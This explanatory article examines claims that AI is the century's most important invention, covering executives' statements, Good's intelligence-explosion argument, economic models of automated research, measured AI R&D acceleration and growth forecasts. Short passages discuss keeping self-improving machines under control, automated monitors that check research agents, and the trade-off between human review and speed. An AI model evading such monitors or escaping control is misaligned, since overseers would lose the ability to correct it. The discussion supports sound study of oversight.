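# Why organisations pursue advanced AI as the most important invention of the century

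## What does it mean to call AI the most important invention of the century?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people do with their minds, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or writing a computer program. Most of its recent progress comes from neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until their output fits a large body of examples. ChatGPT, which made the technology familiar to the public, runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from text. Companies already sell such models widely, but when their leaders call AI the most important invention of the century, or of all history, they mostly mean future systems that would do far more than today's.

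A few of these companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They depend on others for chips, buildings, money and permission.

| Kind of organisation | Examples | Part in the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist laboratories | OpenAI, Anthropic | Train frontier models and sell access to them |
| Large technology companies | Alphabet (owner of Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Pay for research and data centres out of established businesses; some also own stakes in the laboratories |
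| Chip and cloud suppliers | Nvidia, AMD, Oracle, Microsoft | Sell processors or rent out computing power |
| Investors | Venture capital funds, sovereign wealth funds, SoftBank | Supply money years ahead of profits |
| Governments | United States, China, members of the European Union | Fund research, buy systems, regulate developers, restrict chip exports |

The sums committed to advanced AI have grown quickly. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) listed OpenAI among the heavily funded laboratories, with $1 billion in pledges. A decade later, *Sam Altman ennustaa superälyä vuoteen 2028 mennessä* (2026), an article on the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja, put OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft, Oracle, AMD and Nvidia at hundreds of billions of dollars.

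### Four terms

Economists call a technology general-purpose when it spreads through most industries and prompts further inventions in them. Electricity is the standard example. It lit streets, then drove factory machines, then made the refrigerator and the computer possible. AI could become a general-purpose technology without getting much more capable than it is now. If a language model drafted letters and checked invoices in every office in a country, and output rose by a few per cent and then levelled off, the model would be a general-purpose technology. But it would fall well short of transformative AI, which Karnofsky defines as AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution.

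Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. AI could be transformative without being that general. Karnofsky's example is a system that might be useless in a courtroom or a classroom, but that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. By doing this, it speeds up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

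Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition Karnofsky quotes, uses the word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. An AI that could do the work of a competent accountant, translator or engineer, but not outperform the best of them, would be AGI but not superintelligence.

Organisations define AGI differently, which matters whenever one of them announces a date for it. In the July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Salkunrakentaja uses a looser commercial definition, human-level performance in most economically valuable tasks. A model could meet the commercial standard for years without meeting Hassabis's.

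### Three claims of different strength

People who rank AI above other inventions often run together three claims that need very different evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. For this to be true, firms in most industries have to adopt AI, reorganise their work around it and build new products on top of it. That can be slow: factory owners took decades to get much out of electric motors because they had laid out their buildings around a central steam engine. But AI doesn't strictly need new capabilities for this, since today's models might be enough if they were cheaper and better suited to each trade. The steam engine and the computer are general-purpose technologies too, so ranking AI above them takes a further argument.

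A much stronger claim is that AI would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Growth rates, the work people do and the way they live would all have to shift for good. Karnofsky thought his one-line definition left too much to judgement, so he described three ways in which AI might meet it:

- AI systems could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives the transition.
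- They could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned more than half of its wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition.

He still called the result far from precise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions of the term and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. For example, it is unclear what would count as a radical change in welfare or power. The paper proposes several levels of societal change.

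People tend to mistake this claim for the weaker comparison with electricity. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Karnofsky worked in 2016, found that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, and suspected that constant talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was partly to blame. The confusion matters because chatbots in every office would be strong evidence that AI is a general-purpose technology, but only weak evidence that it will change the world as much as steam, coal and the factory did.

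The boldest claim is that AI would be the last invention people need to make, an idea that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. For this to be true, machines would have to take over every step of invention in every field: choosing the problem, having the idea, running the experiment, building the result and improving the machines that do all this. Machines that had excellent ideas but needed people to run the laboratory would not be enough. People would also need enough control over the machines to get the inventions they want. Without that control, AI might be the last human invention because it ended people's ability to make others.

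If people no longer needed to invent anything, the world would almost surely have changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution. AI could also transform the economy on that scale by automating existing jobs, while leaving a good deal of invention to people.

### Important by which measure?

People who agreed on everything AI will do could still disagree about how it ranks among inventions, because importance can be measured in different ways. Possible measures include economic output, lives saved, power over other people, and irreversibility, meaning how long the effects last after they can no longer be undone. Comparing AI with a few other inventions shows how much its rank depends on the measure. Antibiotics and nuclear weapons date from the last century, so they serve here only as points of comparison. CRISPR, the method that made gene editing cheap and precise, and low-cost solar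 power are products of this century and therefore rival candidates for its most important invention.

The case for AI is strongest when importance is measured by economic output. Wages make up roughly half of the world's income, so a machine that could do most paid work would affect more of the economy than cheaper electricity could. Solar power mostly replaces other ways of generating electricity, so the gain is the difference in cost, plus any new uses that cheaper power makes worthwhile. Nuclear weapons add almost nothing to what people can buy. Antibiotics and gene editing add some output through healthier workers and better crops, but output is a poor measure of their importance.

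Ranking these inventions by lives saved changes the order. Antibiotics made pneumonia, sepsis and infected wounds usually treatable, and they made routine surgery far safer. Gene editing has so far helped small numbers of patients, mostly people with inherited blood disorders, while solar power saves lives less visibly, by displacing coal smoke. AI has no record close to that of antibiotics, only forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He describes an obstacle in another essay from that year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that a drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Even a perfect drug designed tomorrow would spend most of a decade in testing and review, which is one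 reason he wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments.

Few inventions have shifted power as much as nuclear weapons. Within a few years of 1945 they had changed what states could threaten one another with, while most people's daily work went on as before. Antibiotics, gene editing and solar panels have not had a comparable effect on power, but AI might. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated drone army, which could obey an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

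Irreversibility differs from the other measures because even a small chance of a permanent effect can outweigh a large ordinary benefit. Antibiotics lose some of their effectiveness as bacteria evolve resistance, and solar panels wear out in a few decades. Edits to human embryos, by contrast, would pass to descendants, and a nuclear war could do irreparable damage. For AI, the permanent outcomes that people discuss include humans losing control of the machines and a government that no one can remove. AI's importance could be greatest on this measure, but neither outcome has happened, so there is less direct evidence here than on the other measures.

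Ranking inventions also requires deciding how to divide credit between them. Karnofsky argues that unexpectedly fast progress in AI could bring unexpectedly fast progress in biology, energy or manufacturing, the fields that other candidates for most important invention come from. If AI gets credit for the lives saved by an antibiotic that an AI system designed, then by the same reasoning electricity gets a share of the credit for everything a data centre does. Gizmodo (2018) raised much the same point when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ranked AI above electricity and fire, noting that the servers that run AI need electricity.

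### Who has made the claim

Karnofsky's claim in 2016 was more modest than later ones. He was helping a grant-maker decide where to put its money, and he asked which dramatic worldwide changes might come within about twenty years. He put the chance of transformative AI in that time at 10 per cent or more, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would arrive at 1 per cent or more. He gave meat grown from stem cells a 5 per cent chance or less of competing with ordinary meat by then. AI stood out because its benefits could be enormous, even though it might not arrive in that time. His estimate relied on long private discussions with three researchers, all close friends, including Dario Amodei, and he warned that they were not a representative sample. Amodei's later statements as head of Anthropic therefore do not independently confirm Karnofsky's 2016 view.

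By 2021 Karnofsky had gone further, arguing in the "most important century" series on his blog, Cold Takes, that this century could be the most important ever for humanity. His reason is that advanced AI could speed up science and technology so much that a deeply unfamiliar future arrives sooner than most people imagine. The opening essay, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, suggests that this century's technologies might let our civilisation spread through the galaxy and so settle the galaxy's future for tens of billions of years. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he describes AI setting off an explosion in economic growth and science that ends in a civilisation stable enough to last and able to expand. His argument depends on there being a really good chance of this, and he doubts that as much would follow if the chance were 0.1 per cent.

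Critics have questioned the series' argument from start to end. *The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's most important*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), objects that he promises rigour but makes claims that are vague or seem to shift. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes a guide to the series, also refers readers to the philosopher Will MacAskill for reasons to be sceptical. The simplest reason is that if humanity has thousands of centuries ahead of it, the claim that this one matters most is unlikely before considering specific evidence. The complaint about vagueness also has some force, because explosive growth, lasting stability and expansion into space are separate predictions, and progress in AI is evidence mainly for the first.

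Pichai's comparison predates the series. At the Davos meeting in January 2018, he called AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on" and more profound than electricity or fire, as the World Economic Forum reported in *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). At a town hall in San Francisco at about the same time, he called it only one of the most important things, but kept the comparison. He repeated the comparison on American television five years later, saying that AI goes to the essence of what intelligence is and will one day be far more capable than anything people have seen (Fortune, 2023). The comparison is hard to test because Pichai does not specify a measure of importance in these remarks, and fire ranks high on nearly every one.

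In 2025 Hassabis told the Guardian that the change brought by AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and maybe ten times faster, as reported by Crouse (2025) in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. His essay of July 2026 repeats the figure with a "perhaps", and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes his explanation that the change would take a decade instead of a century. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would be a hundred times the rate of change, but the essay gives no unit for that change, so the figure conveys scale but can't be checked. Within a few lines Hassabis also likens AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire and places the present in "the foothills of the singularity", the point at which self-improving machines would make the future impossible to predict. The essay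 doesn't distinguish between these three claims. According to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026), more than 200 economists and industry leaders had made the smaller but still large claim, the day before he published, that AI would change the world as industrialisation did.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, talks more about dates and capacities than about how AI ranks among inventions. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration," he added, according to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026). Intellectual capacity is another possible measure of importance, but a doubtful one, because it covers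 the amount of thinking that machines could do and leaves out what anyone gains from it.

Amodei's comparisons vary with his purpose. In an essay of January 2026, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes of "almost unimaginable power". In his policy essay he compares AI to nuclear weapons, which reshaped geopolitics, and to the industrial revolution, which reshaped every economic and social issue. Yet when he turns to the rules that AI needs now, he finds the best analogy in cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and saves the comparison with weaponisable nuclear material for a later stage. In September he writes that AI could be the latest in a long line of technological miracles, a description that would also fit earlier advances such as penicillin. He also reports there that AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, which anyone who expects AI to be the last invention would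 look for. Amodei (2026) gives his clearest reason for ranking AI so high in a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he says that AI captures the power of cognition and can therefore bring about great good and great ill, much as the human mind can. The comparisons are compatible, since some describe the present and others a possible future, but someone who reads only one of them will misjudge how much Amodei is claiming.

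These executives all run businesses that stand to gain if people believe them. Quartz reads Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a $30 trillion market, while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. These interests are a good reason to want evidence beyond the executives' word, but they do not settle whether the executives are right. Karnofsky, who had no AI product to sell in 2016, already thought the possibility serious enough to spend a foundation's money on.

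## Why would a machine that can invent matter more than other inventions?

An antibiotic cures infections and a solar panel generates electricity, but neither does much to design its own successor. A machine that could invent might, because it could invent a better inventing machine. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", his term for a superintelligence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under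 control".

People who repeat the sentence often leave out the condition. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) stops quoting just before it, though he adds in a footnote that whether such a machine would be good or bad depends on its goals. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to before 1965, citing a 1959 version by Good and Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he did not mean the idea only as a warning. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes today's language models. He declined to guess how later ones would work, since machines would design them.

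Good had in mind a machine far beyond human ability. Developers today hope to start the same process with machines roughly as good as human researchers, run in very large numbers. OpenAI, for example, aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This version of the argument needs five premises:

1. Invention is intellectual work.
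2. Machines can do that work.
3. People can copy the machines and speed them up, so that research effort is no longer tied to the number of human researchers.
4. More research effort brings faster progress, even as the easy discoveries run out.
5. People can put the results to use.

Good's condition about docility belongs with the last premise.

### Can a machine do the work of inventing?

Much invention depends on physical experiments. Chemists have to make a compound before they can find out what it does, and drugs then go through the years of testing that Amodei complains about. Good's argument can still hold if the process starts in a field where experiments run on computers. AI research is such a field, because researchers can test an idea by changing a program and running it. Machines that became very good at AI research could then turn to chemistry.

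AI research requires computing power as well as ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. An AI system with twice as many ideas would still have to wait for chips to test them, unless it also got better at telling which ideas were worth testing.

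Evidence that machines can do the intellectual part of inventing has grown quickly. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems managed this about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had more or less solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. This comparison matters more, because choosing a new experiment is much harder than repeating someone else's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

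A common doubt is that AI systems find only the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) to an apple-picking robot. The robot clears the low branches, and people still have to climb for the rest. One impressive day of picking is therefore a poor guide to the next, because the robot may already have taken everything it can reach.

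METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried something close to this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the code and let them spend up to $10,000, which on those figures would buy about 4 per cent from human contestants. The models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. The test was hard because people had already found the easier improvements, the estimate of human cost is very uncertain, and the test predates the strongest models of autumn 2026. Still, it shows that a model's score on ordinary programming tasks can be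 a poor guide to its ability to improve something that experts have worked on for a long time.

### Copies are cheap, but not free

Educating one human researcher takes more than twenty years, but once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. This has already partly come true. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

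Running the copies is expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, which would be about $600,000 over a year of working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but the chips could otherwise have run experiments or served customers.

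Thirty thousand copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots and try many of the same things, because they have had the same training. Yudkowsky describes an extreme version of this worry, in which people can build as many machine equivalents of the mathematician John von Neumann as they like, but the easy discoveries are gone and millions of von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one. However, developers can replace all the copies at once with a better model, which no university can do with its staff.

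### Do ideas get harder to find faster than machines get better?

Whether more effort brings faster progress is a question about numbers, and economists have a standard way to write it down. It comes from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make new ones harder.

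As long as people do the research, R depends on how many researchers there are. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of fields from agriculture to semiconductors put φ well below 1, so a steady rate of growth has needed an ever larger research effort. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

Automation changes what R depends on. Suppose that machines do the research, and that their total effort grows in proportion to A, because better technology means more and better machine researchers. Then R can be replaced by a constant times A, and the equation becomes

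dA/dt = k A^(λ+φ)

where k is another constant. The growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If λ + φ is above 1, growth speeds up as technology improves. If it is below 1, growth slows down, even though machines are doing all the work. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a year.

| λ + φ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time until technology is about 1,000 times better |
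|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 115% | 3.5 years | 20 years |

At 1.2 the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so something would have to lower the exponents before then. The bottom row is a more serious problem for Good's argument, because it describes a world with fully automated research and no explosion. When Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumed that λ + φ is high enough.

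For AI itself, the best rough estimate of λ + φ is almost exactly at the border value of 1. Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. In Jones's equation, equal growth rates over a long steady period imply that λ + φ is 1. The inputs are much too uncertain to establish whether the true value is above or below 1. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold, depending on the method and how much of the training process they include.

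Yudkowsky leans towards expecting explosive growth from AI. He argues that past growth may be a poor guide because human researchers have never been able to use the gains from a discovery to get bigger or faster brains, as an AI system in effect could. He attributes the opposing view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson: the world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest the gains from their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, replacing human brains with computers might raise the growth rate without making growth explosive.

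The speed of the loop also depends on a delay that the simple equation leaves out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. Developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build the next one. Yudkowsky illustrates how much a delay can matter with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself, but it doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If none had emerged late, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't argue from this that AI will behave in the same way. He stresses that Fermi knew in advance roughly when his reactor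 would become self-sustaining, whereas nobody understands intelligence well enough to make that calculation for AI.

### The slowest part of research

A research project can't finish before its slowest tasks do. Suppose AI instantly completes tasks that used to take 60 per cent of a project's time, while the rest take as long as before. The project still needs 40 per cent of its original time, so research speeds up by a factor of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Any further speedup would have to come from the remaining tasks.

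Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links, since a chain is no stronger than its weakest link. In 2017 he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones built the idea into a model of economic growth, in a paper that Cunningham and colleagues regard as the foundation of the economics of self-improving AI. When tasks depend on one another, the few that remain hard to improve limit growth, even if most of the others become nearly free. But the model also allows for explosive growth under some conditions, if machines take over the production of ideas entirely.

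As Anthropic's models write more code, the time people need to review it has already become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The amount of code can therefore be a misleading measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its average engineer added about eight times as many lines a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that research output could have risen far less. If other work took up half of an engineer's time and each piece of code needed its share of that work, instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers are now producing a lot of code they once would not have thought worth writing. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

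A company that has automated coding can raise the limit on how much AI speeds up research by automating reviewing too. If AI automates 60 per cent of research time, the speed-up is at most 2.5-fold. At 80 per cent the maximum is fivefold, and at 95 per cent it is twentyfold, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Years of modest acceleration would therefore be weak evidence against a large acceleration later. If the last tenth of the work is very hard, automating the rest would also be weak evidence that a large acceleration is close.

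A shortage of computing power may be harder to overcome than a shortage of human labour. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week needs them whether a person or a machine designs it. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, using changes in the relative price of the two, but got no clear answer. Better AI partly eases the shortage of computing power by bringing in revenue and investment that buy more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But adding chips depends on factories and power stations, so it is slower than rewriting software.

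AI might also improve only some parts of the software. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If training a model requires two computations and AI speeds up only one of them, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the computing time. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then settles down. They think AI will help most where answers are easy to check, such as in making a program run faster, and less with designing a new kind of neural network.

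### Getting from a discovery to its use

An explosion in AI research might have limited effects outside the field. The skills that make a model good at improving algorithms are narrow, and they could improve much faster than the skills needed to run a hospital or design a factory. Cunningham and colleagues think this is the more likely outcome in the near term. AI might solve old problems in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow. It would then fall short of Good's "last invention", at least until the gains spread. They could spread quickly if a narrow system discovered something generally useful, such as a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

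Other people also influence how quickly results are used. In the United States, local opposition helped stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Good's condition that the machine be docile is harder to satisfy as the number of machines grows. An automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's research and engineering agents. In August 2026 it blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system picked out about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them, according to Mint. A blocked action isn't necessarily dangerous. At this scale AI already does most of the monitoring, so control depends on whether the monitors are reliable.

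This condition also conflicts with the speed that makes the argument attractive. Human checks are slow steps, which limit acceleration under Amdahl's law. Developers give up much of the speed unless they remove those checks, which requires them to trust the machines sooner.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Until recently, nearly all of the evidence on this question came from the developers. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, sorts the company's research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that AI either leads or collaborates in more than 90 per cent of the work, and that none of it is fully autonomous. Anthropic compiled the figures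 from its own records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The share of work that AI leads does not translate directly into speed. If the tasks that Claude leads filled 26 per cent of research time and became instant, with nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

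OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent at launching them, and people remain central to the research. These figures are self-reported, but they fit a process in which some steps are very fast and others are slow.

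Staff surveys report the most dramatic productivity gains from AI, but they deserve the least weight. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain is not the whole company's. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

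OpenAI's survey of its own researchers suggests a smaller speedup. The company asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that trade breaks even when agents speed the team up about 1.7 times. If agents made everyone 12 times as productive, keeping them would be worth giving up more than 90 per cent of the team. The two surveys cover different companies and models, but those differences hardly explain so large a gap.

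The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, for which researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They found that scores on the company's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' progress in one. METR widens the range to between 1.3 and 3 times to account for other doubts. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes perhaps 80 per cent of it to AI, though it calls that figure uncertain.

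This was more than some close observers had expected. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's estimates had been rising, from at least 1.5 times in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 times in a later one on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models the company has not released.

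The doubling may be exaggerated. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in general ability, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Infobae also mentions the opposite possibility, that further automation could speed things up more than the current figures suggest. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. It also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

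A doubled pace doesn't show that Good's loop has begun to sustain itself. Anthropic kept adding chips throughout the period, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if computing power and staff stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how far away that point is using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They found that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. If engineers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview, the gain was about 9 per cent a point. The economists think fourfold is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was probably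 lower still.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The 15 per cent figure assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it instead grows tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The gain from each percentage point is probably also rising. In a note for METR (2026), where they both work, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

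Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

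## How large an effect do economists and markets expect?

If AI does make research faster, most people will notice only once the economy produces more or better things. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues' *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) puts growth in American output at about 2.4 per cent a year over the past five years, a rate that doubles output in 29 years. The lowest estimates of what AI will add are below a tenth of a percentage point a year, which would bring the doubling forward by less than a year. The highest estimates put growth at 30 per cent a year, which would double output in under three years.

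### A small estimate and its critics

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He asked how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy times the saving on each, a rule that economists call Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu took his main inputs from other people's research. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, they were:

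- AI might affect about 20 per cent of American job tasks.
- Firms could profitably automate about 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, judging by a study of computer vision.
- AI cuts the cost of the work by about 27 per cent on average.

Multiplying the first two figures gives 4.6 per cent of tasks, and saving 27 per cent on those tasks gives a gain of 1.2 per cent. Labour makes up just over half the cost of these tasks, so the gain falls to about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Extra investment would bring the rise in GDP closer to 1 per cent. MIT Sloan contrasts this with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will raise world GDP by 7 per cent over ten years.

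Some critics objected to the 27 per cent figure, which averages a 14 per cent gain from a model that dates from 2020 and 2021 with a 40 per cent gain from ChatGPT. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an experiment with translators, argues that this mixes two generations of models, and that newer models had already overtaken both. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, found that each year of progress in frontier models cut task time by 8 per cent. Extending that trend gives an average productivity boost of 175 per cent for the coming decade.

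That speedup alone doesn't overturn Acemoglu's result. Work done 2.75 times as fast takes 64 per cent less time, and replacing 27 with 64 in his formula raises the decade's gain from 0.7 to about 1.6 per cent. Even if AI did all the labour in these tasks for nothing, the gain would be about 2.5 per cent, because 4.6 per cent of tasks is a small part of the economy. The formula gives a large effect only if AI takes on many more tasks.

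In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but chose the inputs from their own reading of the research. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, with a median of 0.68, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. When they instead assumed that AI would raise productivity as much as earlier technological revolutions had, they got 0.8 to 1.3 points. In *Ignore the doomsayers*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call the 0.68 a lower bound because it leaves out AI's potential to produce ideas, though they concede that it also leaves out obstacles such as weak competition among AI suppliers.

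*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, mainly objects that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out research. It argues that productivity growth could double if deep learning merely let more fields make advances by spending on computing power. This is a fair criticism of the estimate as a forecast of everything AI will do, but it matters less if the estimate covers only what firms save by using AI for existing work.

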